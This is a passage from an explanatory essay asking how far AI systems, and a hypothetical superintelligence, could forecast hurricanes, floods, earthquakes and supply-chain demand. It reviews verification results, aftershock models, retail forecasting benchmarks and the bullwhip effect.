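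Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably, and a forecaster who has learned the old odds may then do worse than one who admits ignorance. Many people also hope for more than good odds from a superintelligence. Knowing that a city has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year is useful to an insurer, but it doesn't tell anyone when to leave.

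### Steering and preparing

Other readers of the essay replied that an intelligent agent doesn't have to predict everything, because it can influence what happens. One noted that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. Another argued that chaos makes steering easier, since a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect. The push works only if the agent knows the system's state and dynamics well enough. A reader also commented that the agent must keep intervening, because a chaotic system left alone soon drifts off course, and that other agents may work against it.

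In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that we couldn't predict the chess engine Stockfish's moves against us, but could easily predict that it would win. The outcome is predictable because Stockfish can steer the game toward it. They are discussing our forecasts of a superintelligence, but the point also applies to its own plans. It could be confident of reaching a goal without knowing every step in advance, provided that it could respond to whatever happened and had power over the outcome. An AI that controls a company's warehouses can prevent some shortages it couldn't have predicted, but one that only answers questions can't do so unless people follow its advice, and planning wouldn't give either of them control over an earthquake.

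Preparing for an event requires less power than steering it and less precision than predicting it. A sea wall works even if no one knows when the storm will come. Palmer describes relief agencies that send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast probability of extreme weather exceeds a threshold they chose in advance.

The value of a better forecast depends on the cost of acting. Suppose each of the events with chances of 0.3 and 0.7 would cause $5 million in damage, which preparation would prevent entirely. If preparing costs $1 million, it pays whenever the chance is above 20%, so the agency should prepare every time, and knowing which events have the higher chance saves nothing. If preparing costs $2.5 million, the agency should prepare only for the events with a chance of 0.7. Its average cost per event is then $2 million, compared with $2.5 million for an agency that can't tell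 the events apart. The better forecaster has a Brier score of 0.21 in both cases, compared with 0.25 for the other agency, but its forecasts save money only when preparing costs $2.5 million.

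## Storms, floods and earthquakes

Hurricane forecasting is an unusually clear test of whether a machine can outdo experts who already have excellent tools. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and after the season it measures each forecast's error. In 2025, a Google DeepMind model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead with smaller average errors than the center's forecasters. By contrast, nobody has reliably predicted a large earthquake, and neural networks have had trouble beating a statistical model from the 1980s.

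### How an AI weather model works

A conventional weather model takes an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates what happens next from the equations of physics. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of estimate, but it has learned from past weather how one state tends to follow another. The model in the hurricane tests is WeatherNext Cyclones. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe the method behind it, a functional generative network (FGN), which works as follows:

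1. A grid covers the globe, with points a quarter of a degree apart. Each point has six variables, such as temperature and wind, at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and six more at the surface. One state of the atmosphere is therefore about 87 million numbers.
2. During training, the network receives two consecutive past states and has to produce the next one, six hours later. It learns first from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and then from the starting states of the European weather center's own forecasts since 2016.
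3. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as input and repeats the step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. Late in training it practices on runs of up to eight steps, which teaches it to cope with its own errors.
4. At each step the network also takes in 32 random numbers, which slightly change its calculations everywhere on the globe at once. Different random numbers produce different futures, each of which hangs together as a weather map. Four separately trained networks share the work, because they tend to disagree where the training data left room for doubt.

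The network is trained to minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is related to the Brier score. To calculate it for wind speed, we take every possible threshold, square the difference between the forecast probability that the wind stays at or below it and the outcome (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), and add up the squares. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is best on average when the forecast probabilities match the true ones, so a network that predicts only one path when several are possible will score worse on average.

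According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained the cyclone version, WeatherNext Cyclones, on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a historical database of almost 5,000 storms. A storm's path depends mostly on huge air currents, which a coarse global model represents well, but its strength depends on conditions in a small area around its core. Forecasters used to need separate models for path and strength, but WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both.

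A single 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so large ensembles are practical. The system ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and runs 1,000 in 2026. Larger ensembles help most with rare outcomes. If the model gives a storm a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, an ensemble of 50 has about a 60% chance of including no run in which that happens, while an ensemble of 1,000 will include about ten. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's probability, but they don't correct that probability if it is wrong.

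Alet and colleagues' model replaces the part of forecasting that calculates forward in time, but it still relies on physics-based forecasting. Meteorologists build both ERA5 and the starting states by combining observations with a physics-based model.

### The 2025 hurricane verification

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and its collaborators published a *Nature* paper testing the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, it forecast a storm's track, intensity and wind structure more than a day further ahead than the other leading models could with the same accuracy, so its three-day forecasts were about as good as their two-day ones. Google DeepMind says this improvement would normally take a decade. Specialists thought good intensity forecasts needed a much finer grid than the model's 28-kilometer spacing, and the company says it doesn't fully understand why the forecasts are so accurate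 at that resolution.

That test compared the model with other models. For a comparison with people we have the Hurricane Center's own figures. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored the 2025 season by measuring the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. They list the model as GDMI, which Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page on a site where developers share AI models, identifies as the center's processed version of WeatherNext Cyclones. The average errors, in nautical miles, were:

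| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say the model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. That seems a little grudging, since the model's error was 4% smaller at 12 hours but 15 to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The two were practically level at four days, and the official forecast was a little better at five. In the eastern Pacific, there was little difference on the first day, but the model led by more than 20% at four and five days.

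The official forecasters' Atlantic track errors that year were below the average of the previous five years at every range, and their eastern Pacific errors from one to five days ahead were the lowest ever. The center measures skill against a simple statistical model that uses a storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms, but no data on the current atmosphere. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the official forecasts had a skill of 72% against that baseline and DeepMind's had 77%. So some of the best forecasts people had ever made still left room for at least that much improvement.

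The model and the official forecasts were more evenly matched on intensity. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts were better for the first 12 hours and about equal to the model's after that. In the eastern Pacific, they were better at every range. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the center to forecast that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, which it did in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. But over the 2023–25 seasons, the human forecasters detected rapid strengthening more often than the models they had at the time, although DeepMind's was available only in 2025.

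One season is a small sample. The three-day Atlantic comparison uses 103 forecasts from about eleven storms, and forecasts for the same storm six hours apart tend to be wrong in the same direction. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, but there is little room for bias because the errors are measured distances that anyone can recalculate from the published positions.

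The official forecast also relied on computer models. The center's specialists consult many physics-based and statistical models, and "consensus aids" that combine them. In 2025 they used AI models in real-time operations for the first time, including DeepMind's. DeepMind's model was therefore compared with experts who could see its earlier output. Copying its forecasts would have cut their three-day Atlantic error by 18%, but they couldn't have known that in advance. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), an NPR report that covers the model's first season, notes that new models usually take years to refine after their introduction.

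### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

The model's lead has grown since. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives preliminary figures up to September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of any publicly available model, and its five-day errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts.

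DeepMind's model predicted intensity about as well as the official forecast, but the best results came from HCCA, a consensus aid that weights several models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. Such an aid can beat every model it draws on if the models make different mistakes. HCCA's success suggests that no single model, including DeepMind's, yet extracts all the information in the available data about how strong a storm will become.

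Lowry, a meteorologist and hurricane specialist, also says that forecasters don't simply follow the most accurate model because a model's forecasts can swing back and forth from one run to the next. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, had much smaller errors than the official ones but at first jumped around far more. The center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a large evacuation is hard to plan around a forecast that changes direction every six hours. Some of the model's lead in the tables therefore comes from this choice.

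The most publicized case was Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Florida Panhandle near Destin on October 9. The traditional models had favored a weaker, slower storm making landfall farther west, near Louisiana or Mississippi. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by the weather company HurriLab in which the main European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's model was the closest on location and, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. European and American AI ensembles came second, well ahead of the physics-based ensembles run by the same agencies.

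An error of a day in the time of landfall could leave people on the road when the storm arrives, so this was a valuable success, but it was only one storm. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms for the year, and Isaias was the only hurricane. The founder of HurriLab and the former Hurricane Center official who compiled the season's preliminary figures are also co-authors of the *Nature* paper. The Hurricane Center published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so final figures for this season will probably not appear until spring.

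### Weather unlike the training data

A network that learns from past weather might fail when the weather is unlike anything in its records, which is often when a forecast matters most. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed all cyclones of Category 3 and above from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet, then gave it the conditions that had preceded Category 5 storms. It forecast storms that were much too weak. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast strong storms there, apparently because it had learned about them from other oceans.

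Zhang and colleagues found that the European center's physics-based model forecast record-breaking local heat, cold and wind better than several leading AI models did, although the AI models were as good or better in ordinary conditions. The AI models also fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record. This is probably because the equations of physics still apply at temperatures nobody has measured in a given place, while a learned pattern may not.

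Most of this work used AI models that give a single forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer kind, which produces an ensemble of forecasts, on 178 cyclones with at least hurricane-force winds. The researchers work at the French institute INRIA, the insurer AXA and other institutions, and none of them helped to build WeatherNext. For each storm, they turned the ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position.

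On the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, FGN had a better logarithmic score than the European center's physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time. The average gap of 0.93 means that FGN gave roughly two and a half times as much probability density to the storm's true position. An older DeepMind model, GenCast, beat the same ensemble on 78% of these storms. Both AI models had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than across the globe as a whole, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they worked only in ordinary weather.

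Both models still forecast peak winds that were too weak, and their ensembles had calibration errors. The training data may be partly responsible, since ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones. The 2025 storms were new to the models but resembled earlier storms. This result therefore doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because a model can forecast such storms very well and still fail on a hurricane stronger than any on record.

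A consistent bias is at least easy to correct. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on to the European center's AI model, which had badly underestimated the strength of storms. According to Lowry, the add-on cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. But the correction also learns from past storms, so it may not work for an unprecedented one.

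### The two-week horizon

An extra day of warning is a large gain for someone deciding whether to evacuate, but it is small compared with the forecasting limit of roughly two weeks that chaos theory implies. Vonich and Hakim challenged that limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), using GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could easily calculate how a small change in any part of the starting state would change the forecast. They used this to adjust the starting state many times, each time bringing the forecast closer to the weather that had actually occurred.

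Adjusting the starting conditions cut the average ten-day error by 86% for forecasts throughout 2020, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that skillful forecasts far beyond two weeks are possible if the starting conditions are accurate enough.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing how the weather turned out. A starting state consists of millions of numbers, and adjusting them can compensate for flaws in the model as well as for errors in the measurements. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its errors fell by at most 21%, at four days. Some of the adjustments therefore did correct real errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere, but most of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

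Another reason for doubt is that Pangu-Weather seems to lack the mechanism that limits how far ahead weather can be predicted, so it can't be used to test whether the limit exists. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig made tiny changes to the model's starting state. In a physics-based model, such changes grow extremely fast at first, which creates the finite horizon, but in Pangu-Weather they didn't. The real atmosphere apparently doesn't behave like Pangu-Weather. If it did, good enough measurements would let us predict it as far ahead as we liked.

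The adjustments that Vonich and Hakim found were mostly large-scale. This fits Durran and Gingrich's suggestion that large-scale errors often harm forecasts most, and it means that better observations might still extend useful forecasts by some days. It does not support the idea that a machine could predict in June whether a hurricane will hit Florida in September.

### Floods in rivers without gauges

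AI flood forecasting shows that data from other rivers can partly make up for a missing gauge. The earlier example of a river without a gauge, as a case where no amount of thinking can replace missing evidence, was therefore slightly too simple. Nearing and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on records from 5,680 river gauges around the world for *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024). The network learned how rainfall, temperature, soil and terrain combine to produce a river's flow. To test it on rivers without gauges, they hid the records of some gauges during training and then had it make forecasts for those places.

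The network's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global flood model's same-day estimates, or better. The network also identified floods of a size that comes once in five years about as well as that model identified yearly ones.

A flood forecaster can partly make up for a missing gauge with experience of thousands of similar rivers, much as FourCastNet could use storms from other oceans. People hope a more general intelligence would transfer knowledge this way. The transfer works because the same physics governs flowing water everywhere. The forecaster still can't account for rain that nobody has measured or forecast, and its data may not include a dam operator's decision to open the gates.

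### Predicting an earthquake and forecasting a rate

Seismologists distinguish between predicting and forecasting earthquakes. A prediction gives a time, place and magnitude, all specific enough that it would be unlikely to come true by luck. A forecast gives the probability of earthquakes of a certain size in a region over some period. The US Geological Survey, for example, estimated a 72% chance that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would strike the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043.

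If the rate is constant, that is about 4% a year, or roughly 1 in 1,200 for any particular week. Like the yearly chance of a flood, these figures help an engineer decide how strong to make a bridge, but a mayor can't use them to decide when to evacuate the city.

The best-known attempt at a real prediction concerned Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas Fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In the 1980s, US government seismologists estimated a 95% chance that the next one would come before 1993 and surrounded the village with instruments to catch any warning signs. The earthquake came in 2004. The instruments recorded it in great detail but detected no clear warning beforehand.

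Earthquake early-warning systems only detect earthquakes that have already begun. They can give people some seconds' notice because their alerts travel faster than the shaking.

### The ETAS aftershock model

Earthquakes do cluster, and this makes some forecasting possible. The standard tool is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. It treats earthquakes somewhat like infections, in that each one can trigger others, which can trigger more. Leaving out location, the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

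λ(t) = μ + Σ k · 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p,

where the sum runs over all earthquakes so far. The terms are:

- μ, the background rate of earthquakes that no earlier one triggered.
- Mᵢ and tᵢ, the magnitude and time of each past earthquake, and M₀, the smallest magnitude in the catalog.
- k and α, which determine how many aftershocks an earthquake produces and how steeply that number rises with magnitude.
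- c and p, which determine how quickly the aftershocks die away.

Suppose a region normally has one earthquake of magnitude 3 or more every ten days, so μ is 0.1. Let k be 0.01, c be 0.01 days, and α and p both be 1. After an earthquake of magnitude 6, the expected rate of aftershocks is about 10 per day after one day, 1 per day after ten days and 0.1 per day after a hundred days, when it equals the background rate. The expected total for the first day is about 46 aftershocks.

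Earthquakes one magnitude larger are about ten times rarer, so about one in a thousand of these aftershocks would reach magnitude 6. The chance of another earthquake that large within a day is therefore about 4.6%, more than four hundred times the 0.01% chance on an ordinary day. The full model gives a slightly higher figure because it includes the aftershocks of aftershocks. A forecast that raises the chance this much is very informative by the standards of most fields, but more than 95% of the time no such earthquake follows. The first large earthquake, which usually does the most damage, often comes when the model gives only the background rate.

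### Neural networks against ETAS

None of the neural networks tested in *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) beat ETAS at forecasting either when or where earthquakes would occur, even though ETAS has only a handful of adjustable numbers and a neural network can have many thousands. Stockman, Lawson and Werner assembled catalogs of California earthquakes from 1971 to 2021, trained networks designed for sequences of events on the earlier years, and scored them on the later years alongside a carefully fitted ETAS model. They also found that the benchmark machine-learning researchers had been using divided the data improperly between training and testing, and that earlier comparisons on it had left out the models seismologists actually use.

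Other groups have reported small gains. In *Using Deep Learning for Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* (2023), Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues found that their network beat a version of ETAS that doesn't use locations, when trained on more than about 10,000 earthquakes. In *A neural encoder for earthquake rate forecasting* (2023), Zlydenko and colleagues reported an improvement of a little over 4% in the information gained per earthquake. These networks are small by current standards, and a better one may come along. So far, though, ETAS, a formula that fits on one line, has been hard to beat, whereas in hurricane forecasting AI models took only a few years to overtake physics-based systems that thousands of people had spent decades improving.

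At least two explanations are possible. The times, places and magnitudes of past earthquakes may contain little information about future ones beyond what ETAS already uses, in which case progress would have to come from other measurements. Or the patterns may exist, but with too few examples to learn them from. A weather model receives data on the whole atmosphere every six hours and is corrected after each error, whereas a given fault may produce a large earthquake only once in a century or more, and nobody can observe the stress ten kilometers down, where most ruptures begin.

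### Whether large earthquakes give warning

Much therefore depends on whether anything measurable happens before a large earthquake but not before a small one. In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson, Kagan and Mulargia argued that nothing does. In their view, any small earthquake might grow into a large one, depending on countless fine details of stress and friction along the fault. If they are right, most of the uncertainty about the time and size of a large earthquake would remain in practice, even for a superintelligence.

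The strongest evidence on the other side comes partly from the laboratory. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes* (2017), Rouet-Leduc and colleagues repeatedly squeezed and sheared a simulated fault until it slipped. An algorithm could use the fault's faint sounds to estimate the time left before the next slip. Some real earthquakes also had foreshocks. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Japan two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011. But seismologists could identify the smaller earthquake as a foreshock only afterward, because most earthquakes of that size are not followed by a larger one.

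In *The precursory phase of large earthquakes* (2023), Bletery and Nocquet combined more than 3,000 GPS records from the two hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above, looking for a signal too weak to see before any single one. They found that the ground appeared to move faster and faster in the direction that an early slip on the fault would produce. Within weeks the geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard reanalyzed the data and found that the signal largely disappeared once they removed noise shared by neighboring GPS stations. Even Bletery and Nocquet accepted that present instruments could not detect such a signal before an individual earthquake.

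A real precursor would also have to be rare at other times. Suppose a signal appears in the two hours before every large earthquake in a region, and by chance in only one in a thousand other two-hour periods. If the region has a large earthquake every 25 years on average, there are about 110,000 such periods between earthquakes, so the signal will produce about 110 false alarms for each correct one. Because large earthquakes are so rare, even a signal this accurate would be a poor reason to evacuate a city, although it might justify stopping trains.

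A more intelligent forecaster might find a faint signal that everyone has overlooked in existing records, or design sensors to measure slip deep underground. It might also search the records, design the sensors, and establish that there is no usable signal.

### Specialized systems and general intelligence

None of the systems that achieved these gains is generally intelligent. Each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million adjustable parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. FGN can't read a warning, explain a forecast or play a simple game. In forecasting hurricane tracks, it is a real example of the weather program imagined earlier, which beats the experts but is too narrow to count as superintelligent. This case fits well with Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that specialists do better when resources are limited.

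A more modest kind of generality did help. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on global weather data as well as storm records, and the flood network did well on unfamiliar rivers because it had been trained on thousands of others. But this breadth was within a single branch of physics, and these results don't show that a model would forecast hurricanes better if it also knew law or chemistry.

A defender of superintelligence could reply that general intelligence did produce these forecasts, because people with general intelligence built the models. A superintelligence could likewise design a better network, notice that the training data understate peak winds and correct for it, or combine several models as HCCA does. If it did this well, its forecasts would be at least as good as those of any specialized system it could run. This reply makes Goldfeder and colleagues' contrast between specialists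 and generalists less important for forecasting than it first appears.

But it also means the general system would depend on the same things the human builders did: decades of consistent global records, new observations every day, and a quick, unambiguous score for every forecast. Where all of these exist, a capable general system may well find improvements faster than people do. For large earthquakes, it would have only a few well-recorded examples to learn from and might have to wait decades to find out whether its method worked.

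## Demand, stock and disruption in supply chains

The claim that a superintelligence would predict supply chains far better than we do covers two different tasks. One is forecasting routine demand, such as how many cartons of milk a shop will sell next Tuesday. The other is foreseeing disruptions, such as the closure of a strait or the failure of a supplier. Routine demand is a lot like the weather, because forecasters have long records and can quickly check their forecasts. Disruptions are more like large earthquakes, which are so rare that forecasters have few past cases to learn from and few chances to test their predictions.

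### The M5 competition on Walmart sales

The best-known public test of demand forecasting is the M5 competition, which ran in 2020 on Walmart sales data. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes the task as forecasting 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, or 42,840 including totals. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026), which reuses the data, reports that the dataset covers 3,049 products in ten stores from 2011 to 2016, along with prices, special events and the days when the government pays out food assistance.

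Contestants had to forecast 28 days of sales. The scoring rule divides each forecast's error by the typical change in sales from one day to the next. It gives more weight to products that bring in more money and averages the results over 12 levels of aggregation, from one product in one store up to total sales.

Exponential smoothing was the best of the simple benchmarks. It revises the forecast a little after each day's sales. If the forecast is 10 cartons, the shop sells 15 and new sales have a weight of 0.2, the next forecast is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 cartons.

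The winner used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. A tree sorts days into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is lower than usual, and gives each group its own forecast. The program then adds more trees to correct the errors of earlier ones. The winning entry averaged two kinds of LightGBM model. A recursive model uses its own forecast for Monday in place of actual sales when it forecasts Tuesday, while a direct model uses only actual sales.

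According to *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), the winner's error was 22.4% smaller than that of exponential smoothing, a simple method that beat 92.5% of the 5,507 teams. So it was possible to do much better than the simple method, but only about 410 teams did any better. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) see the result as a first challenge to the rule of keeping methods "sophisticatedly simple", which had guided the field for four decades.

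### General-purpose forecasting models

LightGBM has to learn from each retailer's own records. A time-series foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge number of varied series, such as electricity use and web traffic, and it can forecast a new series without further training. These models are more general than the M5 winner, so their results are evidence about whether generality improves forecasts.

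*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced Google's latest model of this kind in August. The model ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. It can forecast related series together and account for planned events. For example, if ice cream sales rose during past promotions, it raises its forecast for the next one.

One of the three benchmarks, *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), contains 23 datasets and 97 forecasting tasks. Its baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, so last Monday's sales become the forecast for next Monday. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which its own model came third. TimesFM-3's error in that comparison was 33% smaller than the baseline's, and its CRPS, which scores the whole probability forecast, was 54% smaller.

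This is only weak evidence about shops, because sales make up just 3,717 of the benchmark's 144,000 or so series, and the baseline is easy to beat. Iyer and Dabbeeru set a harder test. They compared several methods on the M5 data and on weekly sales of 55 breakfast products in 77 stores. They tuned LightGBM for each dataset, and also a "world model", a neural network that tracks the state of each product and carries it forward under the planned prices and promotions. The foundation models ran as published. Errors on the M5 scoring rule were:

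| Method | Walmart products | Breakfast products |
|---|---|---|
| Average of LightGBM and the world model | 0.658 | 0.469 |
| LightGBM | 0.697 | 0.494 |
| World model | 0.709 | 0.490 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.964 | 0.691 |
| TimesFM 2.5, given planned prices and promotions | 0.982 | 0.482 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.184 | 0.722 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.146 | 1.038 |

On Walmart's sales, TimesFM 2.5 had a 38% larger error than LightGBM, and another foundation model, Chronos-Bolt, did worse than repeating past sales. On the breakfast products, TimesFM 2.5 narrowly beat both tuned models once it had the promotion plan, but it didn't beat the average of their forecasts. The comparison doesn't include the next version, TimesFM-3, which may do better.

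LightGBM did badly on products that Iyer and Dabbeeru had left out of its training. On one dataset it forecast only two-thirds of their actual sales, while the world model stayed within 11% on every dataset. Most of the problem came from a label identifying each product, because the labels for the left-out products weren't in LightGBM's training data. When the researchers removed the label, LightGBM did much better on those products but worse on the ones it had trained on.

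Public benchmarks can also overstate the accuracy of a foundation model that was trained on the test data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that of 401 datasets used to test such models, only about 6% were absent from every model's training data. They avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known formulas. TimesFM-3 was the most dependable method, with an error never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given formula and series length. Every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one such case.

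But the classical methods were still more accurate in some cases. ARIMA, which predicts from recent values and recent errors, was 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one type of seasonal series when it had at least four full cycles to learn from. With only two cycles, TimesFM-3's error was 42% smaller than ARIMA's. Broad training seems to help most when a series is too short for a method to learn the pattern from that series alone.

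For products that sell only occasionally, a good score can be misleading. In one of the formulas, an item sells in 30% of periods, about five units at a time. TimesFM-3 had a higher average absolute error than a forecast of zero for every period, because zero is the usual outcome. A shop that followed the zero forecast would never stock the item. The mean of TimesFM-3's probability forecast does about as well as the average of past sales. No forecaster could do much better, because each sale in this formula is independent of earlier ones. In *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026), five foundation models have errors about 30% below the baseline on GIFT-Eval's car parts data. That score also uses absolute error, so part of the gain may come from forecasts close to zero.

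General language models do worse than specialist forecasting models when given only past numbers. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast and found 0.78 for the specialist TimesFM-3, 0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.8. They had chosen cases on which leading specialist models did badly, which makes the specialists' lead more impressive.

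Liu and colleagues then gave the language models hints about what was coming, for example that values would jump at a certain point. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 40.7%, to well below that of any specialist model using history alone. The hints came from the real outcomes, so this measures how well a language model uses reliable information about the future. A real forecaster would first have to find that information. The lowest error, 0.50, came from an agent that combined GPT-5.6 Sol and the same hints with a specialist forecasting model. This supports the reply that a general system can run specialized ones.

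### What a better forecast saves

Better demand forecasts are useful mainly because they let a firm hold less stock. An order takes some time to arrive, called the lead time, and until then the firm has to manage with what it has. It therefore keeps safety stock in case sales exceed the forecast. A common rule is

safety stock = z × σ × √L,

where σ is the typical size (standard deviation) of the forecast error in one period, L is the lead time in periods, and z depends on how rarely the firm is willing to run out. For a 95% chance of not running out during the lead time, z is 1.645. The square root appears because errors in different periods partly cancel.

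With an error of 100 units and a lead time of four periods, the firm needs 1.645 × 100 × 2 = 329 units. Reducing the forecast error by 10% lowers this by 33 units. Cutting the lead time from four periods to three lowers it by 44 units with the same forecast error.

If the errors all go the same way, as when a firm fails to notice that a product is becoming popular, they don't cancel. The same protection then requires up to 658 units of stock. A forecaster who notices such trends early is therefore worth more than the simple rule implies.

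The saving is also limited. If the firm sells an average of 500 units per period, it needs 2,000 units in stock or on order to cover expected sales over four periods, plus the 329. Even a perfect forecast would remove only the 329, or 14% of the total.

Daily sales of most individual products also can't be predicted perfectly. If a shop sells an average of four units of a product a day and its customers decide independently, a forecaster who knows that average exactly will still typically miss daily sales by about two units, or 50%. For a chain that sells 40,000 a day, the typical error is about 200 units, or 0.5%. Relative to sales, this randomness may therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about one shop but very little about the whole chain. A forecaster could reduce the uncertainty about the shop only by learning what individual shoppers plan to buy.

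### Why orders swing more than sales

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers varied a good deal, and the orders that reached the company varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues explain how it can arise even if everyone behaves sensibly.

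Suppose a retailer forecasts demand with the average of the last p periods and orders enough each period to cover the lead time L. When sales rise, the retailer has to replace what it sold and also raise its target stock, because the forecast has gone up for every period of the lead time. If we ignore changes in safety stock, the order is

order = latest sales + (L/p) × (latest sales − the sales that just dropped out of the average).

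Suppose L is 4, p is 10, and sales are 100 a week except for one week at 110. That week the retailer orders 110 + 0.4 × 10 = 114. Ten weeks later, when the week of 110 sales drops out of the average, it orders 96. The manufacturer sees orders rise 14 above the usual 100 and later fall 4 below it, although shoppers bought only 10 extra units in a single week.

If sales in different periods are uncorrelated, the variances of the two parts add up, and Chen and colleagues get

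variance of orders / variance of sales ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For L = 4 and p = 10, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. Orders have at least 2.12 times the variance of sales, which makes their typical swings about 46% larger. With a lead time of one period, the ratio falls to 1.22. Averaging over 40 periods instead of 10 also lowers it to 1.22, but the retailer would then be slow to notice a real change in demand.

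A more intelligent forecaster could remove some of the bullwhip effect. If demand varies at random around a fixed average, the retailer should learn that average and stop revising its target stock, and Chen and colleagues note that the effect then disappears. But average demand often changes. Suppose a perfect forecaster sees that sales have risen permanently from 100 a week to 110. The target stock for a four-week lead time must rise by 40, so the retailer orders 150, which is 110 to cover sales and 40 to raise the stock. The order has risen 50% in response to a 10% rise in sales, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

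The manufacturer sees only the order for 150 and has to guess the reason. The retailer may also be placing one large order instead of several small ones, or stocking up during a discount. Or it may expect a shortage and order more than it needs, because suppliers often ration goods according to the size of each order.

The obvious remedy is for retailers to share their sales data. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), Chen et al. extended their analysis to longer supply chains and found that sharing the data reduces the effect but can't eliminate it. A superintelligence working for one firm could recommend this, but the other firms would have to agree. One that ran the whole chain could share the data itself and perhaps shorten some lead times, although a container ship would still take weeks to cross the Pacific. Its advantage would then come partly from control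 rather than better forecasting.

### Language models and next month's disruptions

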